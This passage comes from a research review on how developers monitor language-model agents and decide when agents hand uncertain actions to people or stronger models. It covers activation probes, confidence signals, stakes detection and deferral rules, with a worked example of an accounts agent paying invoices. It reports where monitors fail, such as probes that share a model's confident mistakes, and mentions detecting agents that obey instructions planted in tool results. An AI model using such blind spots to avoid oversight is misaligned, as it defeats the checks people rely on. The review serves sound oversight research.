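*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares stated confidence with token probabilities and removes whatever the two have in common. The remaining part of stated confidence still predicted whether the model would later withdraw its answer, but hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. If a developer already has token probabilities, asking the model how confident it is may therefore help more in predicting whether it will stand by an answer than whether the answer is right.

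### A probe that reads the answer as the model writes it

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) has the most thorough comparison between probes and the other signals. The researchers wanted to flag made-up names, dates and citations in long answers while the model was still writing. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and repeated some of the work on three other models.

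The researchers needed labels for individual words, since a long answer usually mixes true and false details. They prompted the models for detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the specific details in each answer, searched the web for them, and marked each as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted both unsupported and unverifiable details as made up.

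The labels contain many errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted 904 false details in text based on Wikipedia articles, the labeling process flagged 80.6% of them, along with 15.8% of the details that were still correct. The researchers used the same kind of label for both training and testing on long answers, so the results measure agreement with an imperfect fact-checker.

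The probe reads the activation vector hᵢ at each token, 95% of the way through the layers, and computes:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here w and b are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The highest pᵢ within a name or date becomes its score. Training has to allow for labels that cover more text than the actual mistake. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, but the label covers the whole phrase. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two penalties:

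loss = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ L(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ L(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

L is the cross-entropy (−log p for a made-up detail and −log(1 − p) for anything else), which grows as the score p moves away from its label. The first sum covers every token, with ten times the weight on tokens inside a labeled phrase. The second covers each labeled phrase s and uses only its highest-scoring token. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the emphasis moves from tokens to phrases.

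Suppose three tokens in a made-up phrase score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Penalising each token separately would give a total penalty of about 4.7 before weighting, mostly from the two harmless tokens. The phrase penalty is only about 0.1, because one high-scoring token is enough to keep it low. For a supported phrase, the penalty is low only if every token scores low.

The researchers also trained a version with adapters, small sets of extra weights inserted into the model's layers to make its activations easier for the probe to use. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

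| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Measuring semantic entropy in long answers meant cutting the text off just before each name or date, sampling ten continuations and grouping them by meaning. This takes a lot of computation, and it probably works poorly on long text. A biography can continue with many different true details, so varied continuations don't necessarily mean the model is guessing.

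The probe's lead was smaller or absent in some tests on the 8B model. For short trivia answers, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92. For mathematics, semantic entropy and the linear probe both had an AUROC of about 0.85. The case for probes over sampling is therefore strongest for long answers. Brzezinka found that sampling predicted the Bielik models' wrong answers fairly well, but those tests also used short answers.

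Obeso and colleagues also asked the models whether their own sentences contained a made-up detail. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 for short answers but 0.58 to 0.68 for long ones, and training the models on this question helped only slightly.

The mathematics result is surprising because the probe's training included no mathematics. By contrast, the probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did little better than chance on school mathematics problems. They read the end of the question, before any working, while this one reads the whole solution as the model writes it. Activations at the end of the question may not show that the model will make a mistake in the fourth line of its calculation. An agent that has to calculate a payment may need a probe that reads its working too.

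### What deferring costs in lost answers

Adapters change the model as well as the probe. Without a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities, they lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 70.9% to 63.4%. With the penalty, accuracy was 71.2% and the probe's AUROC on long factual answers was still 0.89.

They used probes trained with this penalty to test the simplest form of deferral. The model answered hard factual questions, and if a probe scored any token above 0.5, the software stopped the model and replaced its answer with "I don't know". For Llama 3.3 70B, the share of questions answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, while accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. For every 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, and correct answers fell from about 212 to 96.

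| Outcome | Without the probe | With the probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 212 | 96 |
| Wrong answers | 549 | 95 |
| No answer | 239 | 809 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the right ones. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of right answers too high for practical use. They also consider the detection rate too low, because even with adapters the probe found only about 70% of the made-up details in long answers at a 10% false alarm rate.

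The loss may be easier to accept for an agent, because a payment sent to a ledger check usually still goes through a few seconds later, while a user who gets "I don't know" is left without an answer. The labels are a more serious obstacle. This probe was trained on facts that a web search can confirm, but Brennick's bank details shouldn't be on the web, so a firm would have to label examples from its own records.

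Those labeled examples are hard to avoid, because activations are much less useful without them. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested measures that need no labels, such as the length of the activation vector and the local outlier factor. These measures predicted whether an answer was right with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.62, compared with 0.76 to 0.89 for the best probes trained on labels.

### Three signals on the same questions

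Ghosh and colleagues compared a probe, stated confidence and agreement among ten sampled answers on the same 842 questions, of which the models had answered 28% correctly. They split the Brier score into parts:

Brier ≈ calibration error − resolution + r(1 − r)

Here r is the overall share of right answers. Resolution measures how well a score sorts questions into groups with different accuracy, which is what a gate needs.

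| Signal | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error of the three, but only because the recalibrated values stayed close to the average accuracy. Such values can be well calibrated even if they don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

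Sampling did better than the probe here, but the comparison favours sampling. Ghosh and colleagues had trained the probe to predict whether the sampled answers would disagree, so it could hardly beat the samples. The probe came close after the model had read the question once, before it had written anything. They also trained a simple classifier on the words of each question. In 9 of 11 factual tests, the classifier predicted disagreement at least as well as a probe at the earliest layer that gave a useful signal. A probe that reads early layers may therefore only be detecting the type of question.

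A probe can also repeat the model's own misjudgement. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models with 7 to 14 billion weights answer mathematics problems and questions about film actors, then asked each model whether it believed its answer. Lu looked at the right answers that a model confidently rejected and the wrong ones that it confidently endorsed. A direction calculated from right and wrong answers in one subject tended to score the endorsed wrong answers in the other subject above the rejected right ones, when it should have scored them below. This happened in all eight combinations of model and subject.

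Lu selected these cases because they showed the conflict, so they may be rare in practice. Probes also did much better than asking the model on the long answers that Obeso and colleagues tested, so they can't depend only on the model's opinion of its answer. But a developer shouldn't count a probe and a question to the model as two independent checks, because both may miss the same confident mistake.

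### The information ceiling

There is a simple argument that activations can't reveal anything a reader of the text couldn't work out. Gao (2026) sets it out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. Let o be all the text the model has processed up to some point, and a its activations. The weights are fixed, so the text determines the activations: a = f(o). A monitor that applies some rule h to the activations computes h(a) = h(f(o)), which is also a rule applied to the text. The best possible reader of the text must therefore do at least as well as the best possible reader of the activations. In the notation of information theory:

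I(y; a | o) = 0

Here y is what the monitor is meant to predict, such as whether the payment is a mistake. Once we know the text, the activations give us no further information about y.

The argument assumes that the reader of the text has unlimited computing power and a copy of f, which is the language model itself. A reader with a full copy of the model could tell whether it learned anything about Brennick Castings in training, but a clerk who has only the accounts agent's full history can't. The argument also assumes that the text is complete. If a provider hides the model's reasoning or its system instructions from the monitor, the activations may contain information that the visible text lacks.

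In practice, activations are useful because they save computing power, time or labeled examples. Gao found that recording activations from one layer of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model added no detectable delay for a single request and a 0.067% delay for a batch of eight. A monitor that uses a second language model to read text has to run that model as well.

Gao also compared monitors that read text, activations or both. The text monitors used word statistics and, in all but the first test, forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model. The table gives their AUROCs.

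| What the monitor predicts | Text | Activations | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Whether the model will refuse | 0.899 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| Whether an agent will obey an instruction planted in a tool result | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.799 |
| Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.871 |

The activations did slightly better in every row. Gao found that adding them to the text reliably helped in the first two tests but not in the two agent tests, which had few independent cases.

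### Does the original computation matter?

A monitor could also save the text and run it through the model again later. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested how much worse this works than reading the original activations. Four open models with 12 to 32 billion weights judged whether the writer of an online anecdote was in the wrong, after the user hinted at an answer. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

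Each monitor was the same model with adapters that switched on only after the conversation had ended, so it could use everything the model had computed. Some monitors used the model's computation on the original conversation. Others used its computation on a changed version, in which the researchers reworded the user's message, packed the whole exchange word for word into a single message, or added a system instruction at the start.

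| Basis for the prediction | AUROC across the four models |
| --- | --- |
| Original computation | 0.96–0.98 |
| Same words with an added instruction | 0.95–0.97 |
| Same words packed into one message | 0.95–0.97 |
| Reworded message | 0.87–0.91 |
| Probabilities of the two possible answers | 0.92–0.96 |
| Asking the model, with no training | 0.64–0.80 |

The original computation gave the best average result for every model, but its lead over the best alternative was at most 0.014. Monitors that used it also did better early in training, which suggests they need somewhat fewer examples. These results fit the ceiling argument that a monitor with the full text and a copy of the model loses very little.

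The activations' lead was often larger on the hardest cases, where rewording the message would have changed whether the hint mattered. The answer probabilities were a strong signal overall but much less reliable on these cases. For one model, their AUROC was 0.275 lower than on the other cases. A developer who compared only the overall averages would underestimate how much the full set of activations adds to token probabilities.

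These monitors all had the monitored model's weights, so the experiment doesn't show how well a different model would do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus*, using three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model that had read the same question. The other model's activations usually worked about as well, probably because the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

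The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now had a consistent advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still none on mathematics. This makes sense if the advantage comes from what a particular model has memorised, since any competent reader can see how hard a calculation is. A familiarity signal concerns this kind of memory, so a model's own activations should help most there, but the measured gain was still small.

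### Monitoring without the weights

A firm that rents a commercial model usually can't read its activations, but it could pass the agent's text through an open model and apply a probe there. In tests by Obeso and colleagues, a probe's AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's answers than on its own model's. The probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller model lacks the information needed to recognise a true but obscure detail. The firm would also have to run a second model, although the result can still arrive before a payment goes out.

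The other option is to watch what the agent does. Dubey concedes that activations work better for anyone who has the model's weights, and designed the step-by-step monitor described earlier for people who don't. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.794 on agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash through its commercial interface. Removing token probabilities from the monitor's inputs made no difference to its main detector in four sets of runs, so the monitor loses little when a provider hides them. Preparing and scoring a step takes about a millisecond.

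Having another language model read the record is slower, but it can catch different failures. A Gemini 2.5 Flash judge detected 55% of failed runs with a 5% false alarm rate. It caught every agent that had drifted from its goal but only 18% of the cases where a tool had returned corrupted content. On the same runs, Dubey's monitor caught every case of corrupted content.

Fixed rules need neither the weights nor a record of ordinary runs. One of Dubey's programs checks whether each tool result has a form that the tool could have produced. It caught 46% of the corrupted results and raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs. Another checks that the agent made every tool call the task requires. Together with the program that recalculates totals, it raised the share of failures caught from 60% to 96%. A similar rule for the accounts agent would hold back any transfer to Brennick Castings that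 the agent proposed without first searching the ledger.

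## How should unfamiliarity and stakes together decide when to defer?

An unknown supplier matters more on an invoice for £50,000 than on one for £50. To weigh unfamiliarity against stakes, we can compare the average cost of acting with the average cost of asking. Let p be the chance that the agent's action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes through, c the cost of asking a reviewer, and q the chance that the action is still wrong after the review. Acting costs pL on average and deferring costs c + qL, so the agent should defer when:

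p > q + c/L

Suppose that asking a clerk costs the firm £20 in time and delay, and that 1% of payments are still wrong afterwards. (These numbers are made up.)

| Loss if the payment is wrong | c/L | Defer when p is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £50 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| £2,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| £50,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0104 |

The agent should make the £50 payment even if the chance of a mistake is 40%, but ask about the £50,000 payment once the chance is much above 1%.

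For payments above £2,000, the clerk's mistakes raise the threshold for deferring more than the cost of asking does. For the £50,000 payment, halving that cost lowers the threshold only to 0.0102, while a clerk who makes a tenth as many mistakes lowers it to 0.0014. The agent gains nothing by deferring to someone who is more likely than it is to get the payment wrong, however large the possible loss.

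The cost c can also include a lower chance of completing the task. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that, on one set of questions, a small agent succeeded 57% of the time when nothing interrupted it and less often under every intervention rule tested.

### Turning a score into a chance of error

The rule uses p, the probability of error, so we have to convert a familiarity score into a probability. For a latent's strength or a Mahalanobis distance of 6.3, we do this using the share of past cases with similar scores that went wrong. That share depends on how common mistakes are overall.

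Take the earlier alarm, which flags 75% of bad payments and 17% of good ones, with one bad payment in a thousand. For a flagged payment:

p = (0.75 × 0.001) / (0.75 × 0.001 + 0.17 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0044

This is below 0.0104, so with q fixed at 1% the agent should pay a flagged £50,000 invoice without asking. That looks reckless, and the problem is the fixed q. If only 0.1% of payments are bad to begin with, a clerk who leaves 1% of them wrong is making things worse. It is more realistic to assume that the clerk misses one bad payment in ten, so that q = p/10. The rule then becomes:

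p > c / (0.9L)

For a £50,000 payment, the threshold is about 0.00044. A flagged payment is well above it at 0.0044, and an unflagged one is just below it at about 0.0003. The flag is therefore worth acting on despite its many false alarms.

Lin and colleagues trace rules of this kind to Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline to answer. In Chow's version, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed amount c for declining, so the classifier should answer only if it is at least 1 − c sure. This is the rule above with L = 1 and a reviewer who never makes mistakes. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the penalty for declining varies from case to case. The accounts agent needs that version because £20 is large relative to a £50 payment but tiny relative to a £50,000 one.

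Chow's rule doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where it is enough to know that the probability is above 0.8. A gate that covers one kind of action with fixed stakes therefore needs an accurate score only near one threshold. If the gate covers payments from £50 to £50,000, the score has to be accurate over a much wider range.

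The low end of that range is the hardest. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes earlier findings that Chow's rule performs badly when the estimated probabilities are far off. Suppose the true error rate for a group of payments is 1%, and the firm has 400 past payments of that kind. It would expect about four bad ones, and the standard error of its estimate would be about half a percentage point. That is too imprecise to show whether the error rate is above or below a threshold of 1.04%, so the firm has the least reliable estimates for the payments where a mistake costs most.

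### Would the reviewer do better?

Chow's rule looks only at the model. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer, in which the model also takes into account who will decide if it passes. With a cost for asking, the total loss over a set of cases is:

Σ [(1 − sᵢ) × model's lossᵢ + sᵢ × (reviewer's lossᵢ + c)]

Here sᵢ is 1 if the model defers on case i and 0 if it decides for itself. If the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, the problem reduces to Chow's. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the loss from deferring as a weight times the reviewer's error, plus a fixed amount, which on average equals the qL + c used here.

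Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. Under Chow's rule, it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved that when all mistakes are equally bad and deferring carries no penalty, the best policy is to defer whenever the reviewer is at least as likely as the model to be right. They train a model to do this by adding "defer" to its list of possible answers and rewarding that answer on examples where the reviewer was right. The training data need only include the reviewer's past decisions, so a firm could use its records of which invoices the clerk approved and which of those turned out to be bad.

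They also show why training the model and the deferral rule together can help. In their toy example, the reviewer is perfect on the larger of two groups. A simple model trained alone to fit both groups fits neither, but one trained together with the deferral rule can focus on the group the reviewer finds hard.

For an unknown supplier, p may be high while q is low. The clerk may know Brennick Castings from past payments, which is the kind of extra information Mozannar and Sontag allow the reviewer to have. But a new overseas supplier may be just as unfamiliar to the clerk as to the model, and then the clerk's approval is worth much less. The model's familiarity score can't distinguish these two cases.

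Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much this distinction matters for language agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent acts through text. They replayed each run to a chosen point and then tried three options from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. They used the outcomes to calculate a policy's regret, which is how much worse its choice was than the best of the three.

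Among situations where the predicted chance of failure was above 0.7, handing over was the best option in 46%, where the expert could still complete the task, and quitting was best in 48%, where nobody could. Rescaling the agent's confidence to match the actual failure rates cut the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the regret unchanged. Rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so two situations that had the same score before still have the same score afterwards.

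With the same features and type of predictor, average regret was 0.513 when the researchers trained it to predict failure and 0.094 when they trained it to predict how well a handover would turn out. These tests used an ideal expert, which favours handing over, and the gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems. Under the rule, a threshold on p is enough only if q is constant or changes in step with p. Otherwise the software has to estimate p − q.

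Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*. They want the agent to ask for help as rarely as possible while limiting missed support, the share of cases in which the agent acted alone but help would have improved the result. They prove that under the best policy, the agent asks whenever the chance that help would improve the result is above some threshold. This chance depends on both the agent and the helper, so no measurement of the agent alone can fully replace it.

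It is also hard to learn, because the software gets data on whether help was useful only when the agent asks for it. Their algorithm therefore also asks about a small random share of the low-scoring cases. The accounts software could do the same by sending the clerk one in fifty of the payments it would otherwise let through. The basic version of the algorithm counts improved results rather than money saved, so a firm would also have to weight each case by its value.

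### Asking before the step that can't be undone

The size of the loss depends on whether someone can reverse the mistake. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong recipient, which may not be. An agent could be equally likely to make either mistake, but usually only the email is worth asking a person to check.

Timing also matters, because deferral is most valuable just before an irreversible step. Suppose a £50,000 payment has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a clerk's review would reduce that to 1%. Not counting the £20 for the clerk, the review saves £4,500 on average if the agent asks before the transfer, but only £1,350 if it asks afterwards and the bank can recover the money in 30% of cases.

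Asking too early is also wasteful. The agent can search the ledger, read past invoices and draft the transfer without committing the firm to anything, and each of these steps may change its estimate of p. Lin and colleagues describe this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which waiting may bring useful evidence but also risks an irreversible action. Choosing when to ask is fairly simple for the accounts agent, because the software can identify the tool call that moves the money. It is harder for an agent whose early choices limit its later ones in ways that are hard to notice. *ReDAct* (2026) lets an agent defer individual steps because errors in such tasks compound.

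A more serious limitation is that the rule minimises the average loss, which makes sense only for a firm that can absorb an occasional mistake. An agent that makes 100 payments, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake. If a single mistake could ruin the firm, the total risk over all the payments matters more than the average loss per payment.

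### What theory guarantees about asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied this kind of problem mathematically. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm. At each step, an agent sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, the chance of avoiding it throughout is:

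μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent never observes these chances. Without a mentor, it would have no safe way to learn, because any action it hasn't tried could be harmless or disastrous.

To avoid asking at every step, the agent has to apply what it learned in one situation to another. The researchers therefore assume local generalisation, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If m(s) is the mentor's action in situation s, the assumption is:

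|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ K × distance(s, s′)

The left side is how much safety changes if the agent, in situation s, copies what the mentor did in s′. K is a constant. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably call for the same response. But if the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the two cases aren't really similar, and a good measure of distance would place them far apart.

Even this assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case an agent either keeps asking the mentor for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. Their positive result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples.

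*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that also have to do useful work. At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent searches its record of past questions for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that action. If the distance between that situation and the current one is greater than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, copies the answer and adds it to the record. Otherwise it follows the proposal. It also occasionally asks at random so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

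The agent judges familiarity by comparing the combination of situation and action with past decisions, which is different from the familiarity a known-name latent detects. If a payment closely resembles ten that the clerk rejected, the situation is familiar but making the transfer is not, so the agent asks. A gate could copy this by measuring distance only from payments that a clerk had approved.

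Plaut and colleagues prove that, with a suitable threshold, both the number of questions and the regret grow more slowly than the number of steps T. Regret here means the total reward the agent loses compared with a mentor who starts from the same point. The agent therefore comes close to the mentor's average performance and asks less and less often, even though some mistakes are permanent.

The guarantee gets much weaker as the number of dimensions rises. If n numbers describe each situation, both quantities have upper bounds that grow roughly as:

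T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The table gives the value of this expression for a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions n | Exponent | Value for a million steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 0.955 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 934,000 |
| 4,096 | 0.9999 | 998,000 |

The agent might ask about 3% of the time when situations vary along one dimension and more than half the time when they vary along ten, because it needs a past example near every situation it might meet. Placing examples 0.1 apart takes about ten along a line of length 1, a hundred in a square, and ten billion in a ten-dimensional cube. The algorithm accepts looser matches in higher dimensions (for a million steps, ε is 0.001 in one dimension and 0.28 in ten), but the agent still has to ask far more often.

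These are worst-case bounds, so an agent in an orderly accounts department might ask for help much less often. Plaut and colleagues also assume the agent starts with no prior knowledge, and they expect that an initial set of examples could improve the bounds significantly. They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use, partly because it assumes the agent can measure distances perfectly.

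### Are distances between activations good enough?

Ordinary cases probably don't vary in every direction of an activation vector. If they did, and the vector had 4,096 numbers, the bound would be almost useless. Payments, for example, may differ in only a few ways that matter, such as the amount, the payee's history and any change of bank details. If a developer could measure distance along those few directions, the agent would have far fewer gaps to fill by asking questions.

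A single familiarity score goes to the other extreme, because it has only one dimension. An agent that used only that score would need to ask few questions, but it would treat all suppliers with the same score alike. Once the clerk had approved a payment to one unknown foundry, the agent could apply that approval to an equally unknown company that a fraudster set up last week. Local generalisation fails here because two cases with the same score call for different actions.

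The same failure can happen with the full activations if the model doesn't encode the relevant difference, as seems to have happened with the misplaced coin in CoinRun. Then the distance between a safe situation and a dangerous one is zero, and no value of K makes the inequality hold. The opposite mistake only wastes time. For example, a distance-based agent would ask many unnecessary questions in harmless Swahili conversations like those in Feng and colleagues' test.

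The theorems assume a distance that respects safety, so they can't be used to check whether the distance between activations does. A developer could test this on past decisions by checking how often a clerk decided differently on pairs of payments whose activations are close together. If that happens often, the distance is unsafe to use, however well it separates unusual cases from ordinary ones.

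### How does a system know the stakes?

The deferral rule also needs an estimate of L, and a bad estimate can be expensive. Suppose a £50,000 payment has a 20% chance of being wrong, but the software treats it as a £50 payment. The threshold is then 0.41 instead of 0.0104, so the agent pays without asking. The expected loss is £10,000, compared with £520 if the agent had asked a clerk with a 1% error rate.

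A probe trained on the model's activations can estimate stakes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They called an interaction high-stakes if the text indicated that the model's output or actions could have serious real-world consequences. Their best type of probe uses one learned direction to measure how high-stakes each token appears and another to determine how much weight that token gets in the total. In one example, the word "jammer" looked high-stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes".

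The researchers trained the probes on examples written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They had it invent situations first and then write realistic requests for each one, because the requests it wrote directly relied too much on obvious words. They tested the probes on six other collections, including medical notes, mental health conversations and requests that involve tools. The average AUROC was above 0.91.

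At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor detected 55%. Neither is good enough to be the only safeguard. But a probe takes roughly a million times less compute to run than a medium-sized language-model monitor. It detects many more cases if the developer accepts a false alarm rate of 20 to 40%, which may be reasonable when an alarm only leads to a second check.

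McKenzie and colleagues tested such a two-stage design. The probe scores every interaction, a language-model monitor also scores those closest to the probe's median score, and the system averages the two scores for those cases. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor, sending 40% of the cases to the second stage worked as well as running the monitor on everything. The combination performed almost as well as the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, and used much less computation.

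Using the median makes sense in these tests because half the cases were high-stakes, so the median falls near the boundary between high and low stakes. If only one request in a hundred is high-stakes, the median case is clearly harmless. A developer would then have to send the monitor the cases near the actual boundary, or those with the highest scores.

Adding just 32 labeled examples from the setting where the probe would be used significantly improved its performance, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted monitor. An accounts department could label 32 payments in an afternoon. The probe would probably need these examples, because nearly all of the accounts agent's conversations are about money and the probe would have to distinguish small losses from large ones.

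The probe also made mistakes that seem to be caused by single words. It classified a question about taking a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its answer when the researchers removed "emergency". Humour sometimes lowered the score of a dangerous request, as did placing the request after a harmless one about a trip to Barcelona. The labels also came from GPT-4o, so the probe may have learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes. People who checked some of the labels mostly agreed with them, but the researchers had already removed the ambiguous cases, which a real system would have to handle.

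### Fixed lists of risky tools

For many agents, a fixed list of tools whose effects are hard to undo is a simpler way to identify high stakes. Lin and colleagues describe a version called capability gating, which grants or withholds whole classes of irreversible operations according to their risk. They suggest that a coarse but reliable division can limit the worst harm when detailed confidence estimates are inaccurate.

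For bank transfers, the list is clearly better than a probe. The software can read the amount in the payment call, so it doesn't need to infer the stakes from activations, and a joke in the invoice email can't lower the amount it reads. It can also add up recent payments to the same supplier, which would catch an agent that splits £48,000 into two transfers of £24,000.

A list works less well for general-purpose tools. An agent can use the same command line to list a folder or delete it, and the same email tool to confirm a meeting or reveal a password. If the developer lists these tools, the agent will ask constantly, but if they are left off, it may cause serious harm without asking. A stakes probe is most useful here, for sorting calls that a fixed rule can't classify. The probe should only add checks, so that a low score never cancels a rule for a listed tool.

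Either approach can include reversibility in L. If the bank lets the firm cancel a £50,000 transfer for two days, and someone reliably checks the pending transfers each morning, the loss from a mistake may be closer to £50 than to £50,000.

To combine stakes with familiarity, suppose that past records show a 0.1% chance of error in familiar cases and 10% in unfamiliar ones. An automatic ledger check costs 10p and misses one error in five. A clerk, who also looks at the ledger, costs £20 and misses one in ten. The table gives the option with the lowest average cost in each case, using these made-up numbers. Even a familiar case is worth checking when the stakes are high, because the automatic check costs only 10p.

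| | £50 at risk | £50,000 at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | Act (£0.05) | Check the ledger (£10.10) |
| Unfamiliar | Check the ledger (£1.10) | Hand over to the clerk (£520) |

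## What happens when agents hand over uncertain actions?

In 2026 several research teams built agents that hand over uncertain steps. They tested whether an uncertainty score picks useful moments to step in and whether stepping in improves the results, but none of them used a familiarity signal to decide when to hand over.

### Passing steps to a stronger model

*ReDAct* gives an agent two models. The small one reasons about each step and proposes an action. If a score for that action is above a threshold, the large model takes over the step and reasons about it from scratch. The score that worked best comes from output probabilities:

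u = −(1/L) Σ log p(token)

L is the number of tokens in the action. If an action has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, u is about 0.51. The researchers call this score perplexity, although it is the logarithm of perplexity.

Perplexity distinguished helpful steps from unhelpful ones better when it was computed on the action than on the reasoning that led to it. On 2,411 steps labeled by GPT-5.2, the AUROC was 0.684 for the action and 0.616 for the reasoning.

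The main test used 400 household tasks in ALFWorld, with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one. Handing over about 15% of steps to GPT-5.2 raised the success rate from 68.3% to 80.8%. GPT-5.2 alone succeeded in 78.3% of tasks, and the 2.5-point difference could be due to chance. Running all 400 tasks cost $9 with the small model alone, $16 with deferral and about $45 with GPT-5.2 alone.

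Handing steps to GPT-5.2 at random raised success to 77.0%, and choosing the uncertain steps instead added about four percentage points. Most of the gain therefore came from using GPT-5.2 for some of the steps. In MiniGrid, where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door, choosing steps by uncertainty beat random handovers by only two points, but it required fewer calls to GPT-5.2 (697 against 892).

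In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) let a model with 1.5 billion weights hand over to one with 7 billion partway through an answer. The task was to write short Python programs without tools. Shaikh estimated the small model's chance of success from running averages of three quantities, all based on output probabilities: the entropy at each token, the probability of the chosen token, and the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. The software handed over a problem as soon as the estimate fell below 50%, which happened for 37% of the 257 problems, on average 29% of the way through the answer.

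The two models together generated about as many tokens as the small model would have generated alone, because the small model abandoned bad answers early instead of finishing them. When it finished every answer before any handover, reaching similar accuracy took 1.41 times as many tokens. These token counts understate how much computation deferring takes, since the larger model uses more computation per token.

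*Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes a system in which a small model on a local device can call a larger one in the cloud. A probe reads the small model's activations as it reasons and predicts whether it has settled on an action. If so, the software ends the reasoning and uses the action's perplexity, which is calculated from output probabilities rather than activations, to determine whether to defer to the larger model.

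On school arithmetic, this system cut the average reasoning from 173 tokens to 18 and still raised accuracy. On Python problems, it cut the reasoning from 1,183 tokens to 422, but deferring a third of the problems only offset the accuracy lost by reasoning less. On questions that require several searches, it used 43% fewer reasoning tokens than deferral after full reasoning, and on a simulated household robot it used 64% fewer.

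| Experiment | Deferred | Small model alone | With deferral | Stronger model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *ReDAct*, household tasks | about 15% of steps | 68.3% | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| *ReDAct*, key and door | about 15% of steps | 85.5% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| Farzaneh and Simeone, arithmetic | 26% of problems | 85.2% | 89.0% | 90.6% |
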